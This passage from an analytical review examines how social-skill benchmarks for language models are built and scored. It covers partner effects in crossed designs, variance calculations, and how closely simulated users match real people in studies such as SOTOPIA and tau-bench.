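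Two tasks help explain why these are separate advantages. In the cooperative one, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Each has a private list of friends, with their hobbies and employers, and is told not to simply read out the names. The characters want the same thing and lack only the information on each other's lists. Once they can see both lists, they only have to say the name. The mindreaders did about as well as the script, and both did significantly better than the models with private information. The shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation on average in the scripts, compared with 39% when the lists were private. One scripted character says he is there to meet new people, then immediately asks whether the other man knows Jacob, the only person on both lists.

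In the competitive task, a sale between a buyer and a seller with different target prices, the mindreaders did significantly worse than the script. A buyer who knows the seller's target still has to get the seller to accept less, and the seller can refuse, whereas a model that scripts both sides can make them agree. Scripted sales ended in a deal 94% of the time, while models with private information reached one only 30% of the time and tended to walk away when agreement looked unlikely.

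Hidden information accounts for much of the skill in the party task, where a good player has to ask questions, remember the answers and narrow down the possibilities. In the sale, hidden information matters less than the other person's independence. A conversation that lacks both is closer to a test of fiction writing. Researchers do not always report which arrangement they used. Zhou, Su and colleagues had to read the code of one well-known simulation to find out, and they propose a standard form for stating what each character can see.

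Zhou, Su and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations from new scenarios and tested it again in the arrangement with private information. Its average goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93. It barely improved in the party task. It had learned from the scripts to name a friend early, but it named the wrong friends because it couldn't see the other list. Its scores improved more in the sales tasks, where the share of conversations ending in a deal rose from 30% to 93%. They attribute this mostly to an agreeable style rather than to better bargaining. If they are right, the goal scores rose mostly because the model had become easier to deal with, which fits the description of construct-irrelevant variance.

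The believability scale did badly in this experiment too. Human raters found the scripts clearly more natural than the conversations between models with private information, whose turns were often wordy, but GPT-4's believability scores barely differed. GPT-3.5 scored 9.35 in both arrangements, and Mixtral scored 9.35 and 9.26. The raters chose between pairs of dialogues while GPT-4 rated them singly, and there were only 30 human judgments per comparison, but naturalness is half of what the scale is supposed to measure. Later models may well do better at every one of these tasks, but an all-knowing arrangement would still leave out part of the skill.

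### Predicting people and dealing with them

Many tests ask the model what someone believes, wants or will do next, instead of having it hold a conversation. Psychologists call the ability to work this out *theory of mind*. For people, a good result on such questions is some evidence about behaviour, because we expect someone who knows what a friend is about to do to use that knowledge. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that evaluators cannot assume this of language models. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting another agent's behaviour, from *functional* theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to it.

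They separated the two with rock, paper, scissors. The model played 100 rounds against a partner that made the same move every time, and it also had to predict that move. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured adaptation by the average regret per round:

regret = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

where T is the number of rounds, r*ₜ is the reward that the best possible play would have earned in round *t*, and rₜ is what the model earned. Against a partner that always plays rock, perfect play has a regret of 0 and random play a regret of 1.

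Llama-2 70B predicted 96.8% of its partner's moves but played almost at random, with a regret of 0.971. If it had played the winning reply to each of its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. Random play is the safe strategy against an unknown opponent, but it makes no sense against one that has played rock fifty times in a row. Even when Riemer and colleagues gave Llama-3 70B its partner's actual next move, it had a regret of 0.238, compared with 0.083 for a simple learning program without that information.

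A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, showed the reverse pattern. Its regret was only 0.074, yet it predicted just 63.7% of the moves. It did much worse when the partner's moves depended on its own. These models are old and their scores are out of date, but their opposite failures support the view that neither ability guarantees the other.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers prompted the model. Mixtral predicted 96.7% of moves when it had to continue the record of the game, but 59.6% when it had to answer a question. A model that continues a pattern of "rock, rock, rock" may not be predicting a person in any meaningful sense. Playing rock, paper, scissors is also very different from comforting a friend.

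Some evidence comes from situations closer to conversation. *SI-Bench* (2025) gave models real dialogues between people and had them write the next reply on one person's behalf. Some leading models scored higher than a human expert on the quality of their reasoning, but their final replies were worse than the human's. In *Social Arena*, six of the ten most frequent themes in the annotators' comments concerned behaviour, and complaints outnumbered praise in nearly all the frequent themes. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are weaker at acting than at understanding. The comment counts are indirect evidence for this, since annotators may have more to say about a reply than about the reasoning behind it. Each model also wrote only one reply, so we don't know how the other person would have reacted.

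Literal theory of mind is enough for some purposes. Riemer and colleagues accept that a system that only advises a person may need to predict others well without acting on the predictions itself. A manager could use such a system to predict how her staff will take a reorganization. If a system will talk to the staff directly, correct answers about their feelings are weak evidence of its social skill.

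### One social skill or several?

A single social-skill score makes most sense if it reflects a single underlying ability. If systems that are good at bargaining also tend to be good at consoling people, settling quarrels and keeping confidences, one number would summarize these abilities well, and a short test of bargaining would tell us something about the rest. If the abilities vary separately, the average depends on which of them the test includes.

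Agreement between tests is better evidence that they measure social skill when the tests use different methods. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks of "reasoning" agreed with benchmarks of "knowledge" about as well as they agreed with each other, so the two labels hardly marked separate abilities. The paper also divided the benchmarks into those scored by a model judge and all the others. Being in the same group strongly predicted that two benchmarks would rank models alike, but testing the same concept did not. None of the benchmarks involved a conversation of more than one turn, but most tests with simulated interlocutors also use model judges, and two such tests might agree because their judges give high scores to the same style of prose. A better check would compare tests with different scoring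 methods, such as a simulated negotiation scored by a model and a negotiation with a person, scored by the agreed price.

General ability can also produce agreement. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks. This method looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain many correlated scores. One factor explained 75% of the variance, but it may not be an ability in the psychological sense. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor in such analyses largely reflects the size of the language model, which has no counterpart in human intelligence testing. It proposes a statistical model in which size helps predict abilities and abilities predict scores, allowing for measurement error. The dominant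 factor disappeared when this statistical model was fitted to a large public set of results.

Two tests of social skill could therefore agree simply because large models do better on both. An evaluator can check by removing the part of the correlation that general ability explains. For social tests A and B and a measure of general ability G, the partial correlation is

r(AB given G) = (r(AB) − r(AG) × r(BG)) ÷ √((1 − r(AG)²) × (1 − r(BG)²))

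Suppose two social-skill scores, A and B, correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with a measure of general ability, G. The partial correlation between A and B, controlling for G, is then only about 0.28, so most of their agreement has little to do with social skill in particular. If each correlated at 0.50 with G, the partial correlation would be 0.73, and the case for a distinct social skill would be much stronger. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses similar reasoning for two narrower abilities, theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning. If the two share a common basis, a model's accuracy on one should predict its accuracy on the other better than its general language ability does.

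To show that social skill is distinct from reasoning, it should be enough that social tests agree more closely with one another than with tests of reasoning, even when the methods differ. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) treats the two as theoretically distinct and holds that their scores should be uncorrelated. That seems too strict, because a system that cannot follow a complicated story will also be bad at mediating a complicated quarrel.

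The published scores don't settle whether there is one general social skill. On five of SOTOPIA's seven scales, the four models of 2023 come in exactly the same order, which suggests that there is. But there were only four models, they differed greatly in strength, and one judge scored all the scales from the same transcripts. *Social Arena* has more models and suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues ranked them separately for conflicts, friendships, families, romances and other kinds of scene. Rankings from two random halves of the same kind of scene agreed well, while rankings from different kinds often did not, so noise alone can't explain the disagreement between kinds. The rankings for workplace and business scenes did resemble the ranking for conflicts, but many workplace and business scenes contained a conflict, so the rankings were partly based on the same data.

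Wang and colleagues go further and call social intelligence "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving. They base this on a few models that match others on technical benchmarks but trail them in social situations. However, the smaller models come last in the paper's own ranking, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. (The researchers are mostly from Alibaba, whose own model came second.) Fifteen models are also too few for a serious factor analysis. My tentative reading is that general ability probably explains much of the difference between weak and strong models, while strong models seem to differ in which situations they handle well.

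*NICE* (2026) goes furthest in treating social skill as several skills, dividing social intelligence into 4 categories, 11 dimensions and 34 facets. It argues that open-ended tests combine so many abilities in one scenario that nobody can trace a failure to its cause. The framework came from a literature review and expert opinion, so the 34 facets describe how people think about social intelligence. Testing whether language models vary along the same lines requires analyzing their scores.

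### When part of the construct is enough

A composite score can be useful even if it doesn't reflect a single underlying trait. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to check newborn babies. It adds up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and breathing, which need not correlate with one another. The score combines them because each helps show whether the baby needs help. By this argument, SOTOPIA could justify adding its relationship and secret-keeping scores without showing that one skill produces both. Its weights would still need a justification, which is easier to give for the Apgar score because everyone agrees on its purpose.

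Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed define what they measure as a composite. They recommend measuring the components separately, but say a combined measure can help when no single measure is adequate. Reporting the separate scores next to the total takes almost no extra work and lets readers apply different weights.

A narrow test can be defended in a similar way. An airline that wants to know whether an agent will change bookings correctly does not need a measure of empathy, and τ-bench may serve it well despite its omissions. The narrowness becomes a problem when someone reads the result as a score for social skill in general, or when the omitted part matters to the decision, as courtesy might to an airline that is losing customers. Omissions also do more harm once developers train on the test. A scale that ignores firmness may do little harm while firm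 and pliable systems are equally common, but training for deals can produce a system that agrees to almost anything, as GPT-3.5 did after training on the scripts.

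## How much does the score depend on who plays the other person?

If training on scripts made GPT-3.5 easier to deal with, it also made GPT-3.5 an easier partner for any system tested against it. An evaluator can measure how much scores depend on the partner by pairing every test-taker with every partner on the same tasks, which statisticians call a *crossed* design.

SOTOPIA tested every pairing of its four models from 2023 and found that a weak partner could lower the score of a model that did well with others. In one episode, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b had to find out whether they had a friend in common. GPT-4 asked, but Llama-2 didn't answer, even after GPT-4 pointed this out. Both failed the task, although GPT-4 had done roughly what a skilled speaker would do.

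The partner also affected comparisons between models. Llama-2 trailed GPT-3.5 on every scale except when MPT-30b, the weakest of the four, was the partner. The better model has little chance to show its skill in a conversation that is going to collapse anyway, so an evaluator who used only MPT-30b as a partner could have missed the difference.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) applies the crossed design to haggling, using five models released in 2025, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model buys from and sells to every model, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiates over the same 600 product listings, so differences between pairings can't come from the products. Pairing a model with itself also shows whether its way of bargaining ends in deadlock when both sides use it.

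### When the partner is a person

On SOTOPIA's 20 hard tasks, people role-played 40 conversations with GPT-4 and 20 with each other, without knowing who or what their partner was. Both GPT-4 and human raters scored the conversations.

| Test-taker and partner | Goal score, GPT-4 as judge | Goal score, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with people | 4.85 | 5.25 |
| People with GPT-4 | 5.95 | 6.53 |
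| People with people | 6.15 | 6.05 |

The scores of 4.85 and 5.95 come from opposite sides of the same conversations, so both the test-taker and the partner differ. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4 and people who also had human partners. In that comparison, people scored 1.30 points higher with GPT-4 as judge and 0.80 points higher with human raters, though the 0.80-point difference was not statistically significant.

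The two rows for people differ only in the partner. People scored 0.20 points higher with a human partner than with GPT-4 when GPT-4 was the judge, but 0.48 points lower when humans were the judges. These conversations therefore don't show whether GPT-4 was an easier or a harder partner than a person.

Zhou and colleagues did not include GPT-4 playing with itself in this comparison. Evaluators would most want this fourth combination, because it would show whether GPT-4 earns the same score with a simulator as with people. Even then, the result would apply only to a 2023 model and 20 unusually difficult tasks.

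### Why the partner matters

Some partners concede more easily than others. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 play a phone buyer with a target of $454, it sometimes opened by offering that amount, so any further bargaining raised the price above its target. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to propose a compromise, while people held out for their own choice. A person should therefore find it easier to bargain with GPT-4 than with another person. The human raters' scores fit this prediction, but the scores GPT-4 gave as a rater do not.

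A partner's competence can help or hurt the test-taker, depending on whether the two share a goal. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, a program picks a move that would earn it 3 points if its human opponent played well, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program picks a move that would earn 8 points if its human partner made the best choice, and it gets 1 when the human makes a mistake. Most of SOTOPIA's scenarios are fundamentally cooperative, which may be why weak partners lowered scores there. In a test made up of sales scenarios, weak partners might raise scores.

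Models can also do well together because they share habits. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Programs that had trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

Something similar may happen between language models from one developer. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that models generally closed more deals with opponents from their own series. The pattern was strongest for Gemini models, and GPT-4o-mini was an exception. If two series each close more deals with their own members, the match itself must matter, because a series that simply agreed more easily would be the easier partner for both. As with GPT-3.5 after its training on scripts, more deals need not mean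 better bargaining. Still, a developer who tests a model with a simulator from the same family may get a flattering result.

A simulator can also drift out of its role, as MPT-30b and Llama-2 often did in SOTOPIA. *When Harry Meets Superman* (Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim, 2025) limited its generated dialogues to eight turns because earlier research had found that models noticeably drift from their assigned character after that. SOTOPIA's episodes can last 20 turns. If a simulated hostile customer turns into a helpful assistant by turn 12, a test-taker who uses many turns will face a friendlier customer than one who finishes quickly. Newer models may stay in role for longer, and an evaluator can check this by comparing the simulator's early and late turns.

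### Splitting a score into its parts

In a crossed design, we can write each score as

score = mean + test-taker effect + partner effect + pairing effect + noise

The mean is the average score over all test-takers and partners. The test-taker effect is how far a system's average lies above or below the mean, and the partner effect is how far everyone's scores rise or fall with a given partner. The pairing effect is any remaining difference that recurs whenever a particular system and partner interact, for example because they share a habit. Noise is the variation between runs of the same pair.

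In an invented example, three test-takers (A, B and C) each talk with three partners (P, Q and R). Each pair's score is an average over so many runs that we can ignore the noise.

| | P | Q | R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5. The test-taker effects are +1 for A, +1 for B and −2 for C. The partner effects are +1 for P, 0 for Q and −1 for R. Without pairing effects, A would score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 with P. A actually scores 8, so the pairing effect is +1. The same arithmetic gives −1 for A with Q, −1 for B with P and +1 for B with Q. The other pairing effects are zero.

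A and B tie overall, but A leads by 2 with partner P and trails by 2 with partner Q. An evaluator who used only P would conclude that A is better, while one who used only Q would choose B, and each would get the same result every time they repeated their test. C comes last with every partner, so any one of them is enough to show that C is the weakest.

The partner effect cancels out of a comparison if all the test-takers have the same partner. It matters when test-takers have different partners, as when candidates face different interviewers, or when the absolute score matters. For example, if the pass mark were 5.5, A and B would pass with P and fail with R. On τ-bench, changing the model that plays the customer has moved scores by up to 9 percentage points, which could easily decide whether an agent passes.

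The pairing effect is specific to one test-taker and one partner, so it does not cancel. An evaluator has to run each pair more than once to estimate it, because with a single run, A's score of 8 with P could result from a good match or a lucky conversation.

### More partners or more repeats?

Suppose an evaluator can afford 100 runs per test-taker. She could hold all of them with one simulator or divide them equally among ten. Both test-takers meet the same simulators, so partner effects cancel and only pairing effects and noise remain. The standard error of the difference between two test-takers, which is the typical size of the error in that difference, is then

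standard error = √(2 × (pairing variance ÷ number of partners + noise variance ÷ number of runs))

The formula includes the 2 because each test-taker contributes its own error. If the pairing variance is 1 and the noise variance is 4 (again, invented values), the standard error is √(2 × (1 + 0.04)), or 1.44, with one partner. With ten partners, it is √(2 × (0.1 + 0.04)), or 0.53.

| Partners | Runs per test-taker | Standard error of the difference |
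|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.32 |

Doing a hundred times as many runs with one partner hardly helps, because repetition reduces only the noise between runs. One run with each of ten partners gives a better comparison than 10,000 runs with a single partner. One partner would be enough if the pairing variance were close to zero, but an evaluator can't know that before trying several.

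The error bars usually reported with a score can hide the problem. An evaluator who ran 100 conversations with one simulator and looked only at how much they varied would calculate a standard error of √(2 × 0.04), or 0.28. That figure is correct for repeating the test with the same simulator, but it is too small by a factor of five if the score is meant to apply to partners in general.

The formula assumes that the partners are independent random draws from the population the evaluator cares about. Ten characters played by one model may not meet that assumption. Even if they differ in age, temper and goals, they may all answer questions the way that model does, and they would then provide less information than ten independent partners.

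### Partners the test-taker has never met

Developers can create a pairing effect unintentionally. If they adjust a system until it does well with a particular simulator, its score will partly reflect how well it suits that simulator. Before most current tests existed, researchers who train programs to play games together dealt with this problem by testing the programs with partners not used in training.

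In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) tested how programs that learn by trial and reward behave with unfamiliar players. They call the setting and its rules the *substrate* and the other players the *background population*. Each test scenario combines a substrate the tested programs know from training with a background population they have never met. In "visitor" mode, the tested programs are the minority and may have to adapt to the other players' conventions. In "resident" mode, they are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their way of cooperating still works when a few strangers are present. Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Its successor, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), also required the background population to be unfamiliar.

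Some programs did well in training and badly with the strangers. The clearest cases came from two coordination games in which Leibo and colleagues had rewarded some programs for the whole group's results. In training, these programs did about as well as others that had learned to maximize their own reward, but with the strangers they scored close to random play. Everyone they met in training cooperated, so they had learned only to cooperate, and less cooperative strangers could exploit them. On average over all the games, though, programs rewarded for the group's results left the strangers better off than programs that maximized their own reward did, and a score for the test-taker alone doesn't record that.

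These programs moved around a simple two-dimensional world and did not talk. Language models have been trained on a vast range of conversation, so they should depend less on any one partner. But Occhipinti and colleagues found that the small model Llama 3.1 8B coped better with unfamiliar topics than with unfamiliar partners. They had it write dialogues between film characters, some from the same film and some from different ones, such as Harry from *When Harry Met Sally* and Superman. Judges then tried to pick the speaker's biography out of three. The study involved a single model and tested only one part of social skill, whether a character remains recognizable. Still, it suggests that an evaluator who varies the scenarios but keeps one simulator may be leaving out the harder variation.

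Carroll and colleagues tested AI players with models of people and then with real people. They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by putting onions in a pot and serving the soup. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between people, divided the recordings into two sets, and trained a program on each set to imitate human play. They used one imitator as a training partner for an AI player and kept the other for the test.

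Programs that had trained only with copies of themselves or with other programs played very well with those kinds of partners. With the held-out imitator, they struggled to match a program that simply copied human moves. Programs that had trained with the first imitator did much better. Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern with real people, though it was weaker. In this case, tests with the simulated partner correctly identified the better training method but overstated the difference.

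The closest equivalent for language models is a 2024 contest that Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation, such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to join a strike. Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed through the memory, rules and prompts they built around it. For two months, they could test their agents once a day on published scenarios. The organizers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with new partners.

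The average score in the new scenarios was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the published scenarios. Unfamiliar partners can't explain the whole difference, because the settings also changed and some of the new scenarios included uncooperative partners by design.

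The five best agents and a baseline agent then played one another. The previous leader came last of the six by Elo rating, a measure based on who outscores whom, and fourth by three other ranking methods. The agent that had been fourth by Elo now came first by all four methods. As with A and B, the order seems to depend on the partners, but some of the change may be noise. The leader had been only 24 Elo points ahead of the eventual winner, which by the usual formula means it would have beaten the winner about 53% of the time. In the final, the winner finished 128 points ahead of the former leader, which corresponds to about 68%.

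### When all the partners make the same mistake

Using more partners, or unfamiliar ones, makes the score depend less on any one partner's quirks, but it doesn't correct for faults they all share. In the Concordia contest, even the unfamiliar agents ran on Gemma 2, so an agent that happened to suit that model's tendencies would have had an advantage throughout.

If a test-taker that suits one of the evaluator's ten simulators tends to suit the others, with a correlation of 0.5 between its pairing effects, the ten provide only as much information as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent partners. The standard error would then rise from 0.53 to 1.09. With 100 simulators and the same correlation, it would still be 1.04.

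If every simulator gives higher scores for long, courteous answers, the calculation counts a test-taker's advantage from writing them as a test-taker effect, and the evaluator can't distinguish it from skill using her own results. Suppose five simulators give a system scores of 6.6, 6.8, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.5, while people would give it 5.0. The simulators' scores average 7.0 with a standard error of about 0.15, so the result looks precise even though it is two points too high.

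Simulators can share such gaps even when they learned from human behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared people playing *Overcooked* with programs trained to imitate them, measuring each player's share of the onions and of the deliveries. The imitators covered only part of the human range in the three kitchens examined, and the paper concludes that tests with them cannot compare training methods comprehensively. If no imitator plays like the people in the missing part of that range, averaging over more imitators won't show how well a test-taker would play with those people.

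An evaluator can detect the error by using some human partners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) recruited 40 people to play *Overcooked* in two of its most complex kitchens. Each person played six rounds, each with a different program, in random order. A clumsy or impatient player therefore affected the scores of every program they played with, and the comparison did not depend on who was paired with which program.

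## Do simulated users behave like people?

An evaluator can look for errors that all simulators share by having people play the simulator's part and comparing the results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this for τ-bench. They recruited 451 people online to play the customers in all 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as simulated customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every conversation.

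Each person read the customer's instruction, typed messages to the agent, stopped when the task seemed finished, and filled in a survey. Three groups each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations in total. Comparing the groups shows how much people differ among themselves, and a simulator can't realistically be expected to match people more closely than they match each other.

### Four kinds of behaviour

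Zhou and colleagues measured behaviour on four dimensions. *Communication style* covers the length and politeness of messages, and how much length varies. *Information pattern* covers how much the customer reveals at the start and how many order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers each message contains. *Clarification* covers hedging, expressions of certainty, questions and pushback. *Error reaction* covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. Most of the measures are rates, such as the percentage of a customer's turns that contain "please" or a similar word. The overlap between a simulator's rate M and the human rate H is the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

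overlap = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

It equals 100 when the two rates match and about 67 when one is double the other. The table gives its value for four of the reported gaps for GPT-4o.

| Share of customer's turns | GPT-4o | People | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% | 7 |
| Polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% | 48 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | 67 |
| Changed approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | 61 |

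In one retail task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave these details in full sentences and said it couldn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish, and GPT-4o took three.

The User-Sim Index is an unweighted average of six scores, each from 0 to 100. The first four are the dimension scores. The fifth measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people, across five bands of task difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 71.2.

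More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, and Claude 3 Haiku narrowly beat Claude Opus 4. Scores tended to rise with general capability only in the GPT series, so we can't assume that the next generation of models will close the gap.

The overlap measure compares averages, so it doesn't capture how much customers differ from one another. If half of real customers say "please" constantly and the other half never do, a simulator that makes every customer moderately polite could still score 100.

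### Easier customers, happier customers

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the top ones. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". Simulators supply the relevant details early, keep cooperating when the agent makes mistakes and rarely show impatience, so the agent has less to work out.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. People may also lower the success rate by role-playing carelessly. A person who forgets half of the customer's request can make a competent agent fail τ-bench's check of the database. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen out poor role-play, which should have removed the worst cases. The screening may also have removed some natural behaviour, since in a trial GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that one researcher had accepted.

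Simulators also generally rated the agent higher than people did. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey for conversations that people had held, its ratings exceeded theirs by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall performance. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so subtracting a constant from all its ratings would not correct them.

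People disagreed with τ-bench's scoring rule as well. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1. Neither judgment is sufficient alone, because customers can't see the database and may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order, and the rule doesn't measure customer satisfaction.

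### How far the Carnegie Mellon results reach

The behavioural measures rely mostly on matching words, which is crude. For example, "instead" counts as a sign that a customer has changed approach, but one participant used it simply to state a request, which was to exchange some luggage for the same set "just in red instead". The measures of error reaction also cover all of a customer's turns, whether or not the agent had just made an error, so they don't show how customers respond to a particular mistake.

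All the human participants talked to GPT-5.2. When Zhou and colleagues tried five of the simulators with a Gemini agent, the simulators' ranking stayed much the same, but no people talked to that agent. The participants all lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. With only three human conversations per task, the study provides little evidence about any single task.

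The participants were also playing a part. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulators with real purchases, criticizes using role-players as a baseline. A τ-bench instruction fixes the customer's goal, so neither a simulator nor a person following it can decide not to take the flight after all. In the 1970s, role-playing students refused requests more readily than students who believed the requests were real, and a customer with no money at stake may also behave differently from one who has paid. The Carnegie Mellon results therefore show how simulators differ from people who play customers, and the difference from actual customers could be larger or smaller.

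### Why helpful models make easy customers

A language model starts as a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it to be a useful assistant, rewarding answers that are complete, clear and well organized. People asking for help usually write differently. They leave things out, make typos and add details when the assistant asks. An evaluator who tells an assistant to play a customer is therefore asking it to suppress much of what its training as an assistant taught it.

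Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found evidence for this explanation when they trained models to write users' messages. Training a base model this way produced better predictions of real users' words than training a model that had already learned to assist. They also found that models tended to simulate users less well the better they were as assistants.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the bias inside a model. They had the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 read 720 real dialogues and reflect on each one twice, first as the user and then as the assistant. They subtracted the model's average internal state as the assistant from its average internal state as the user, and called the resulting direction the user role vector. They could then shift the model's internal state in this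 direction while it wrote.

Without being pushed towards the user or the assistant, the model wrote requests for help that scored 1.51 out of 5 for resembling a user's. Pushing it towards the user raised the score to 3.76, and pushing it towards the assistant lowered it to 1.05. For a request about flat-pack furniture, the model pushed towards the user wrote two short sentences asking for help. When pushed towards the assistant, it instead explained how to lay out the parts and tighten the fasteners, roughly the instructions a user would have been asking for. Directions for traits such as "accommodating" and "cooperative" pointed modestly away from the user direction.

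A simulator's knowledge can also make it behave unlike a real user. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) took real conversations up to the point where the assistant challenged or endorsed something the user believed, then compared the user's next message with a simulator's. When challenged, the main GPT simulator changed its pushback far less than real users did and tended to restate its request instead. Whether it disputed the assistant depended much more on whether the assistant was wrong than on whether the assistant had challenged the belief. It even corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users.

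### Other ways to check realism

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, started from a thousand real conversations with chatbots in 16 domains rather than asking participants to role-play. Their framework, *realsim*, summarizes the user's task in each conversation and has a simulator attempt the same task with another chatbot. It then compares the real and simulated users on eight dimensions: intent, feedback, emotion, personal identity, knowledge, message length, linguistic style and errors.

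Liu and colleagues compare whole distributions where they can. For categories such as types of feedback, they use the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

where p(c) and q(c) are the shares of real and simulated messages in category *c*. Suppose real users give no feedback in 70% of messages, negative feedback in 20% and positive feedback in 10%, while simulated users do so in 60%, 5% and 35%. The distance is then ½ × (10 + 15 + 25), or 25 percentage points. No single simulated message need look odd for the distance to be large, so a judge who reads dialogues one at a time could easily miss the problem.

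The simulated users generally caused less friction than real users, as in the Carnegie Mellon study. They gave more positive feedback, expressed more joy and disclosed more about their lives. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the general-purpose models that Liu and colleagues prompted to play users wrote 309 to 2,102.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations held by 146 people with 1,856 held by simulated users. Both groups planned trips, recipes, gifts or ways to learn a skill. People more often worked through a problem step by step, while simulators tended to ask for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The two groups were similar in whether they explored a topic broadly or in depth. Some of the differences may come from the assistants or the tasks, because the people talked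 to assistants from several developers and had 79 different tasks, while the simulators talked only to GPT models and had 22.

A more direct test of realism is whether a judge can tell simulated users from real ones. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trained simulators to pass such a test. A model judge rated them more human-like than simulators trained in other ways, and rated GPT-5 little better than a small untrained model. In another test, 360 people picked which of two replies a real user had written. Human judges are a useful check because a simulator that learns to satisfy a model judge may learn what that judge rates as human-like, even where real users write differently.

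Some developers use "realism" to mean consistency with the simulator's instructions. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, uses a model to judge whether each message fits the simulator's assigned profile, goal and knowledge. Those instructions come partly from real customer conversations or from experts, but the model doesn't compare the messages with human ones, so a simulator that faithfully played an implausibly patient customer would still be rated well.

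### Looking human and having a human effect

How humanlike a simulator is does not reliably indicate whether test-takers will behave with it as they do with people. In the Carnegie Mellon results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index, yet the agent's success rate with it differed from the rate with people by 0.081, no more than the rates with different groups of people differed from one another. GPT-5.1 behaved much more like people on the four dimensions, but the agent's success rate with it differed from the rate with people by 0.172.

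Across all 31 simulators, the average of the four behavioural scores correlates at only about −0.15 with the error in the agent's success rate, so simulators that behave more like people tend to produce only slightly more accurate success rates. The error is a noisy measure, so the true relationship may be stronger. A simulator can also produce the right success rate through errors that offset each other, for example by revealing too much, which helps the agent, and forgetting part of its request, which hurts the agent.

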